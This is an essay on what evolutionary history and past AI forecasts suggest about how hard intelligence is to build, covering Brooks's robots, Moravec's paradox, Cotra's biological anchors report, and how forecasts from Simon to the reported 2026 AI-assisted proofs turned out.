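The history of life, like chess programs, provides evidence about which parts of intelligence are hard to build, because evolution has produced intelligent animals and left a rough record of how long each stage took. Some people infer from this history that AI researchers started with the easy part when they chose chess. Others infer that human-level AI must be achievable, since a blind process has already produced human-level intelligence.

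### Brooks's argument and his robots

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued against starting with chess by listing when various kinds of organism appeared. The last column of this table, calculated from his dates, shows how much of life's history had passed by each one.

| Arrival | Years ago, according to Brooks | Share of life's history already past |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 0% |
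| Photosynthetic plants | about 2.5 billion | 29% |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 84% |
| Insects | 450 million | 87% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Primates | 120 million | 97% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.9% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | over 99.999% |

A few of these dates look too early today, including the one for primates, but correcting them wouldn't change the pattern. Brooks concluded that reasoning, language and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce. This ability took most of evolutionary history to develop, so Brooks inferred that it is much harder than the rest. On that view, a researcher who begins with chess is starting with something that evolved very late.

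Brooks tried to build his robots in evolution's order. He built their control systems in layers, which he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a whole behaviour by itself, and the designer adds new layers on top of old ones that already work. The bottom layer of his first robot, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. A second layer chose a random new direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered towards distant places. The upper layers could override messages in the lower ones for a fraction of a second at a time, but they still responded to the pushes from obstacles, and the reflex that halted Allen in front of an object kept working unchanged.

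Genghis was a one-kilogram, six-legged robot that walked over rough ground. Its control layers let it stand up, walk without sensing anything, adjust to the ground using force sensors, lift its legs over obstacles and follow people by their body heat. It kept no central record of its position, or even of the position of a single leg, whereas a conventional controller would have used such a record to work out commands for each leg. Brooks believed that this scattered control made Genghis robust on rough ground.

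The robot Herbert wandered around offices taking empty drink cans from people's desks, although its behaviours sent each other no messages. When the laser system found a can, it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with the can. The arm's program got no signal from the laser system, but it monitored the wheels and began its own search when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract as if it had found the can itself. Brooks's slogan for this was that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps checking the world doesn't need an internal description that may be out of date.

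Both robots are good evidence that a machine can cope with a messy place without a detailed internal model of it. But neither robot went on to reason, so they don't support the claim that reasoning is simple once a machine can cope with such a place.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed a similar pattern in what machines could do. In 1988 he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox.

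Moravec's own explanation was that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both very well and without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and selection has had little time to improve it. People are therefore slow and clumsy at it, and a machine doesn't need to be very good to beat them.

This claim is more careful than Brooks's because it compares machines with people. It explains why the human standard is so high for walking across a room and so low for chess. It doesn't require chess to be a simple problem in itself, and with Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of play, it isn't one.

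Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, explained the same pattern differently. He thought people are least aware of what their minds do best, which makes those skills the hardest to reverse-engineer. A programmer can ask a chess master why a move is good and write down the answer, but nobody can say how they recognise a face.

The two explanations have different implications for language. Language evolved recently, and Brooks put it among the simple late additions, yet for decades hand-written programs such as STUDENT could not master it. Minsky's explanation fits this better, since people speak fluently without being able to state the rules they follow. It also suggests that perception should get easier for machines once they learn from examples, because then nobody has to write the rules down. That has happened with labelling photographs and recognising speech, though much less with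 robots that have to use their hands.

### Why slow to evolve need not mean hard to build

Brooks's inference depends heavily on the starting date. Life spent its first three billion years as cells and very simple organisms, and much of what evolved in that time was chemistry. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses an estimate that the first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago. If that is right, then by Brooks's own dates fish appeared about 50 million years later and humans took another 550 million years, so reasoning took most of the time since the first nervous systems.

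Evolution went on improving eyes and limbs throughout those 550 million years, so that reversal isn't conclusive either. But if the dates support opposite conclusions depending on the starting point, engineers can't use them to judge which problem is harder.

Judging the difficulty of an evolutionary step by how long it took has a deeper problem, which *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) illustrates with an example quoted from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. In Hanson's example of a success, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks took less time than the others, but the other three took about equally long, although the last was a hundred times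 harder than the third. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about a quarter of an hour in a successful run.

People studying the fossil record can see only a success, because if any necessary step had failed, nobody would be here to study it. The time a step took reflects its difficulty if the step was easy, but hardly at all if it was very hard. A hard step that took a billion years on Earth might usually take ten billion, or a trillion.

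Shulman and Bostrom also point out that engineers have advantages over natural selection. Engineers can run their machines on electricity, without reinventing the chemistry that gives cells their energy. They can aim directly at intelligence, while natural selection favours it only when its benefits for survival and reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. A better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young benefits little from being able to learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. This suggests that engineers could be far more efficient, but nobody knows by how much. Shulman and Bostrom thought the gain could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

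Brooks reported a rival interpretation of his dates, in which evolution sped up once it had symbols and representations, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can skip the earlier stages and start there. He rejected this because mobile robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than robots like his. He argued that unless designers build a machine's symbols up from its sensors and motors, the symbols won't match what it can sense and do.

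That is a fair argument about mobile robots. It is weaker for systems that don't have to move, and language models have since made a lot of progress in reasoning while mostly skipping the morass. But they don't quite vindicate the rival reading, because they learned from text by people who had bodies and senses, and their makers didn't build them from hand-written symbols.

### Kirsh's objection to starting with insects

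If winning at chess is poor evidence of progress towards general intelligence, we should also ask whether behaving like an insect is good evidence. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) thought robots like Brooks's were well worth building, but he was not convinced that wandering, avoiding obstacles and following corridors were the route to higher abilities.

Kirsh interpreted Brooks as claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh used "concept" to mean the ability to pick out what several things have in common and then combine it with other ideas. Someone with the concept of red can see that an apple is red and also consider whether the paint should be red.

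Kirsh's example of an activity that can do without concepts was a jigsaw puzzle. A player can find the next piece by looking, and doesn't need to plan ahead because a correct placement never spoils a later one. Kirsh called behaviour like this situation-determined. It works when the surroundings contain enough clues to select a good action and no action that looks good leads to a trap. Chess programs search because many chess moves that look good do lead to traps.

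Kirsh argued that much of ordinary life is like chess in requiring people to think beyond their immediate situation. That situation may be enough to guide someone pouring tea, but making tea for guests means knowing how many are coming, getting out enough cups and arranging them on a tray so that they don't fall on the way to the parlour. People also predict what others will do, take precautions against dangers they can't yet see, and follow advice given from someone else's point of view. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect crutches and so recognise the friend from further away. Robots built from simple reactive parts can store a little information about the future, but Kirsh doubted that they could handle many possible futures.

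Brooks had partial answers. His later robot Toto recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors, assigned a small piece of its network to each one and linked the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. It used the resulting map to find its way to a chosen place, although it had no central store of data. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his programme named after one of his papers, also quotes his protest that he had never banned all representation and that partial models of the world were acceptable. This makes his position more defensible but less radical. The same history quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's 1999 judgement that researchers will find more evidence of internal models as tasks become more concerned with things that are distant, abstract or non-existent.

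Brooks had already conceded that both sides had only "vague hopes" that their results would generalise. He wrote that traditional AI researchers demonstrate sophisticated reasoning in impoverished settings and hope their ideas will carry over to complex ones, while he demonstrated simple tasks in complex, noisy settings and hoped his ideas would carry over to sophisticated tasks. He also thought it unfair to dismiss his robots for what they couldn't yet do, just as it would be unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. That is reasonable, but a defender of chess programs could also argue that it is unfair to dismiss them because they can't walk.

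### Evolution as an existence proof

A more optimistic argument relies only on the fact that human intelligence evolved. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

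The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks no physical process could produce intelligence. The words "before long" are harder to justify, because they depend on evolution not having needed extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of such a planet would look back and find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved nearly everywhere. Because of this observation selection effect, we may not be able to learn anything about the odds from evolution's success here, since planets where it failed have nobody to observe the failure.

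Whether it tells us nothing depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and discover you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who actually exist. You start at even odds between heads and tails. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads but only 1% are if it landed tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms should make you favour heads by 100 to 1. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. You therefore start by favouring tails by 100 to 1, and finding yourself in one of the first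 ten rooms brings you back to even odds.

The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, because there would be that many more observers like us if it did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. Without the assumption, the existence of humans doesn't help show how easily intelligence evolves, and one has to look for evidence that observers weren't bound to find.

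The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever along separate lines. Humans could have existed without any of this happening, so the selection effect doesn't explain it away. These cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal doesn't take extraordinary luck.

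But the evidence doesn't extend to human-level intelligence, which has evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an octopus brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up. They compare it to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that don't transfer easily to other tasks.

The timing of human evolution provides a little more evidence. Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. If all of them happen within the habitable period *T*, the chance that they are finished by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Earth has used up about 4.5 of perhaps 5.6 billion habitable years. With seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets that complete them would have done so this early, and with a hundred steps almost none would.

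The same model implies that at most one hard step probably happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. This gives Brooks some support, because the last stage in the evolution of human reasoning then probably didn't require a long series of improbable events. But one very hard step would be enough to delay engineers.

### Training compared with natural selection

Arguments about evolved organisms usually contrast them with designed machines. That contrast fits Deep Blue. It also fits Genghis, despite its resemblance to an insect, because people wrote its layers by hand, and Brooks listed automating that work among the problems he still had to solve. The contrast fits a trained network much less well. People choose the network's structure and its measure of success, but they must then study its behaviour to find out how it works, much as they would with an organism.

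Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error, and by how much. It then adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Natural selection instead works on random mutations, with no calculation of which changes would help. Organisms that happen to do better leave more descendants.

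Evolution and gradient descent are still more alike than they look. If one makes many small random changes to a network and keeps only those that reduce its error, the average of the kept changes points in the same direction as gradient descent. Progress is much slower, though, because in a network with *n* parameters a typical random step has only about 1/√*n* of its length in that direction. With a million parameters that is a thousandth, and half the random steps increase the error.

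A larger difference is that evolution changes genomes, while gradient descent adjusts the working network directly and keeps the result. Genomes build brains, which then do most of their learning within one lifetime. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that AI developers don't start a learner from scratch, let it take billions of learning steps, make one small change to its design and then delete everything it learned.

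Pope argued against people who expect AI to make a sudden leap in ability because humans did. In his account, the human leap came when culture let each generation build on what the last had learned. AI training already preserves its progress, so it has no similar bottleneck. The argument also weakens optimistic forecasts based on evolution, because if evolution and training are this different, the speed of one is a poor guide to the speed of the other.

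In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different lesson from evolution, arguing that animals owe much less to learning than AI researchers tend to assume. A spider can hunt from birth and a colt can walk within hours, which leaves almost no time to learn. Their genomes must therefore supply much of the brain structure these abilities need. Zador suggested that AI researchers look for such structure as well as for better ways of learning.

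The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. It holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections, and naming one target among roughly 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome has to contain compact rules for growing a brain instead, and Zador thought that this limit, which he called the genomic bottleneck, might favour wiring that works in many situations.

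One reply, which Zador himself made, is that training has to give a network what a person gets from both evolution and childhood. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which Cotra estimates is about a hundred lifetimes of reading. A child learns from far less, but starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while GPT-3 started with random parameters.

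Researchers may also know that a compact blueprint exists without being able to find it. Cotra considered whether they might soon design a network that needed only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. She calculated that if they could, training a model with a brain a tenth the size of a mouse's to learn new video games about as well as a person should cost only a couple of million dollars. By 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learned complex games within minutes, so she doubted that such a network could be designed soon.

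The success of language models counts against Tooby and has also given Zador's critics a better argument. Zador may well be right about spiders and colts, but the basic design of a language model contains very little that is specific to grammar, arithmetic or programming. For these abilities, at least, a great deal of data was a workable substitute for innate structure.

### The biological anchors report

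If evolution shows that intelligence is possible, it might also give an upper limit on the computation needed to produce it. One can estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on a computer, and then estimate when people could afford that much. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of animal neural activity in one year. They started from about 10²⁴ insect neurons alive at any time and raised the figure to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. Depending on the detail of the simulation, they arrived at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, although the inputs they list give a low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶. They concluded that a century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close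 the gap without large gains in efficiency.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used this kind of estimate to forecast when human-level AI would arrive, a question the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked her, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. As Epoch AI summarises it, her approach treats the brain as a "proof of concept", so the computation that produced it should also be enough to train a comparable machine. Cotra counted that computation in six ways, which she called anchors. The lowest anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while that person grows up, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

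The highest is the evolution anchor, which covers every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm that she credited with 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Six hundred million years is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. So:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

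Shulman and Bostrom's figures give a total of about 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ if their computer runs for a year, so Cotra's estimate is towards the low end of their range. She was sceptical of the evolution anchor and gave it only a 10% weight.

Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that neurons need something to react to, just as a program learning Go needs a board. Simulating a world like the one in the video game Minecraft would add almost nothing to the total. Simulating a planet with realistic weather might add many orders of magnitude, and Sempere doesn't know how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this problem and thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably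 work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for anything close to human intelligence.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's total another way, by estimating how much computation the energy Earth has received from the Sun could have powered at the efficiency of a human body. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's total. The two estimates are close for numbers this large, but the check doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because it also counts only what organisms computed.

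*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* raises a more basic objection, dismissing the total as meaningless because nematodes account for over 90% of it and what individual nematodes computed has no bearing on how humans evolved. This goes a little too far, because Cotra used nematodes as a stand-in for our own small ancestors, and the number of animals exposed to selection does matter. But most of the worms alive at any time were not our ancestors, so the figure is better as a generous upper limit than as an estimate of the computation needed to train an AI.

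The report's overall forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) defends most of the method. Cotra was right that progress would come mainly from more computing power, and close to right about how much companies would spend on it. Her big mistake was to expect, based mainly on one study of image classifiers, that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model puts the date at about 2030.

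Alexander also found that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that if a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, one should also distrust the estimates in the middle. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued at the time that biological comparisons couldn't yield a date and that new methods would probably make the calculation obsolete. Alexander and his critic disagree about whether that happened. Since 2024, developers have improved models' results a lot by letting them work longer on each problem before answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count, while his critic considers it exactly what Yudkowsky meant.

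The critic is right that an average of bad guesses doesn't become good just because it lands near a sensible one. Still, the forecast went wrong because of its assumed growth rate for computing power, not its biology. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the evolution anchor was 18 orders of magnitude away in 2020. If effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's model assumed, reaching the anchor takes about 32 years. At the 10.7-fold rate that Alexander reports for the years since, it would take about 17, if such growth could last that long. Changing the growth rate therefore moves the date by 15 years, even with the same biological estimate.

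## Forecasts made from narrow successes and how they turned out

Cotra explained how she reached her forecast, so Alexander could say exactly where it went wrong. Most forecasts about AI have been only a sentence or two long, and many came from people who had just seen a program do something impressive. Even so, we can ask what success the forecaster relied on, what they predicted and by when, and whether it happened.

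| Forecast | What it rested on | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | Programs that knew the rudiments of chess | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program that found proofs | 1967 | Missed, but true by 2026 at the latest |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Probably the same early programs | 1980 | Missed, and still not true |
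| A scientist on CBS, 1961: something close to the robots of science fiction | Not stated | 1971 to 1976 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI "substantially solved" | Programs for games, mathematics and simple language | Within a generation | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1990: computers will beat the best chess players | The trend in chess programs' strength | 2000 | Happened in 1997 |
| Legg, 2008: AI will pass human level | Growth in computing power and data | Mid-2020s | Disputed |

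### From 1957 to the early 1970s

Simon made the first two forecasts in a 1957 speech, which a journal printed the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, which describe the successes he had in mind. Simon, Newell and Shaw had written a program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and one composed music using the counterpoint of Palestrina. Simon warned that there were still very few such programs.

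The list was varied for 1957, so Simon and Newell weren't extrapolating from chess alone. But every item was a beginner's performance or a small, well-defined problem, and they expected world-class results within ten years. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who recalled laughing at the chess forecast at the time because they knew "too much about chess".

Simon still defended his predictions sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory. In an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), the computer scientist William Rapaport asked where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon told him, and added that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. He was partly right, because computers did eventually do what he said they would in chess and mathematics, but chess took four times as long as he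 had predicted.

Critics most often quote Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it in some job even if machines are better at every job. Simon's expectation therefore doesn't make his claim about machines' abilities any less bold, and that claim was wrong.

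His forecast of which jobs people would keep is more impressive. It included manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of face-to-face service. This is close to Moravec's paradox, and he made the forecast 28 years before Moravec published his version.

It is unclear who made the 1961 robot forecast. Mitchell attributes it to Shannon, but the transcript of CBS's *The Thinking Machine* identifies the speaker only as "Scientist 2", and MIT's *The Thinking Machine* names Shannon as one of several scientists in the film. If it was Shannon, he was more careful elsewhere. Muehlhauser quotes him telling a panel that year that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". Shannon suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own. This describes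 modern neural networks fairly well, although they run on digital computers. The best-known robot from around 1970 that might fit the forecast was Shakey, built at Stanford, which according to one historian could barely negotiate straight corridors.

The mathematician I. J. Good also made bad forecasts, though he did not base them on clever programs. He thought the hard part was to make a machine as clever as a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". A machine with a baby's intelligence would then follow at many times the expense, and soon after that a machine that could design better machines. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 his guess was 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years.

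One narrow success did turn out to be a first step. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple learning machine, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Mitchell rightly quotes this as an early example of overconfidence, but she also describes the perceptron as a precursor of today's deep neural networks, which do talk, see and write. By 1970 Minsky and Papert had shown how limited such machines were, so someone who dismissed the perceptron then would have had good reasons, but would still have been wrong about where the approach could lead.

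Opinion at the time was more divided than the famous quotations suggest. At the 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The majority who expected it within 50 years were too optimistic, but the largest of the three groups, who expected it to take longer, may have been right.

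### After Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

Claims about later successes were often too vague to be proved wrong. Mitchell cites a description of Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution". IBM called Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, "a first step into cognitive systems". Neither description includes a specific outcome or date. An IBM executive made a more definite claim, that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. IBM made medicine one of Watson's main businesses, then sold much of that business in 2022.

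AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has a better record as a first step, because its successor's learning method worked on chess and shogi too. But DeepMind described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus's reply that charades is much harder for a machine, since it takes acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking. Whether Go is one of the hardest problems depends on whether one means hard for people or for machines, and success at it looks like a much bigger step if one assumes the two are the same.

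### Scoring the sceptics

*What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) examines the common belief that Hubert Dreyfus said computers would never play good chess. Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, mentioned that a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. By 1997 *Newsweek* had turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. The day after Deep Blue's victory, Dreyfus protested on television that he had always said computers could in principle play world-champion chess.

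The 1965 report supports him on that. He wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and he accepted that chess is such a problem. But he also listed chess among the "uncomputable games", meaning games that computers couldn't master in practice. In Martin and Williams's reconstruction, he reasoned by elimination. A computer might trace the whole game tree, find a mathematical shortcut, or use rules of thumb to discard bad moves, and he thought none of these would work for chess.

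The game of nim can be won with a shortcut. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. With rows of 3, 4 and 5, a player writes the numbers in binary as 011, 100 and 101, then writes 1 for each column with an odd number of 1s and 0 for each column with an even number, which gives 010. Taking two matches from the row of three changes this result to 000, and a player who leaves 000 after every move is certain to win. A 1951 computer called Nimrod played this way without looking ahead.

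Nobody had a shortcut like this for chess, and the full tree of moves was too large to search. Dreyfus also expected rules of thumb to fail, because experts know when to break them and can't put that knowledge into further rules.

Martin and Williams think Dreyfus overlooked a fourth possibility. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen with success. Sometimes it played such a move without any search. The machine could therefore use the masters' judgement even though nobody had put it into words. Martin and Williams compare this to a language model's use of human writing. The comparison is good, but Dreyfus's argument has a simpler flaw. A program doesn't have to play perfectly to beat the world champion, so a deep but incomplete search can be enough.

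Papert came close to saying this at the time in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). His criticism, which has held up very well, was that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess instead of how well they could play, and never considered what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, which beat him soundly. A computing newsletter printed the game with a line from Dreyfus's report claiming that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

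That was a fair reply, but Papert quotes another passage that clearly was a prediction. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and put chess and Go in one of the two that he thought nobody could program. He wrote that significant progress in those two "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example. This forecast failed, because Greenblatt's program, Deep Blue and AlphaGo all ran on digital computers.

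Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight". He notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the day. Read that way, Dreyfus was right about language, which hand-written rules never mastered. He was still wrong about chess, because Deep Blue's basic method was the one Shannon had published in 1950. Dreyfus was right that the early successes wouldn't scale up as quickly as Simon expected, but he misjudged which problems would remain hard.

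Other sceptics made worse forecasts. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that computers couldn't translate, because translation requires intuition and computers can't have it. Computers now translate, whether or not they have intuition.

Mitchell's 2021 paper can be held to the same standard. She listed conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than a year and a half later. She expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, and no winter has come in the five years since. Her example of charades still partly holds because a chatbot has no body to mime with, but language is no longer the obstacle. She also said that machines often couldn't use what they had learned in new situations, though she has since become less certain of this.

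Her broadest example was common sense, which she called an umbrella term for what today's AI lacks. If the term covers whatever is missing, the claim that AI lacks common sense can't turn out false, so it deserves no more credit as a forecast than IBM's "first step".

### One program or a long trend

Simon and Newell based their forecasts on a handful of programs at a single moment, but other people have used decades of data. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected records of how quickly machines improved at various tasks. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports her finding that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

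Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, had believed the opposite, partly because of Go. In 1997 the best Go program had beaten an eleven-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour, and a program first beat a professional without a handicap just months before AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol. Grace's data showed that AlphaGo was a real jump, but that Go programs had been improving gradually for years before it. Alexander had been looking at the dates when machines passed famous milestones, which can make steady progress look sudden.

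Simon and Newell's forecast was wrong because chess programs in 1957 were at the bottom of the human range, and ten years was far too little time to cross it. By 1990 Kurzweil had several decades of results to extrapolate from, and the date he predicted was only three years too late. His task was much easier, since he was predicting a few years ahead for a method that was already improving steadily.

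A trend also lets a forecaster avoid saying which method will succeed. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be surer of superhuman intelligence than of the process that would produce it (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Kurzweil argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so overall progress continues. Legg reasoned similarly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil, because he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades.

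These forecasts assume that some method will reach the goal, not necessarily the current one, so they don't commit the first-step fallacy. They also assume that the quantity on the graph is the one that matters, which can be badly wrong. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal output doubled as a guide to technological progress, and he later extended the law to thought. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date is closer to the current AI boom than the one Simon forecast in 1960, but this doesn't make coal output a sound basis for forecasting AI.

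### The mathematical results of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's language model. In the hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 where the zeta function equals zero, and those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI had helped solve since September. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

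The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute its permanent increases faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

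*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. They were too cautious by nine years, whereas Simon had been too optimistic. Their error also shows that the slow progress Grace found in chess doesn't predict how fast machines will improve at everything else.

Alpöge's own part was substantial. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026) reports that he directed the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. A sceptic could therefore say that the machine did not work alone. Deep Blue also relied on people, since its engineers put in their chess knowledge beforehand, but Claude went past what its human partner knew.

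Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Naming it in advance should give it some weight as evidence, because it rules out choosing the test after seeing the result. But people had also named chess in advance, and Hofstadter was wrong to expect that chess would require general intelligence.

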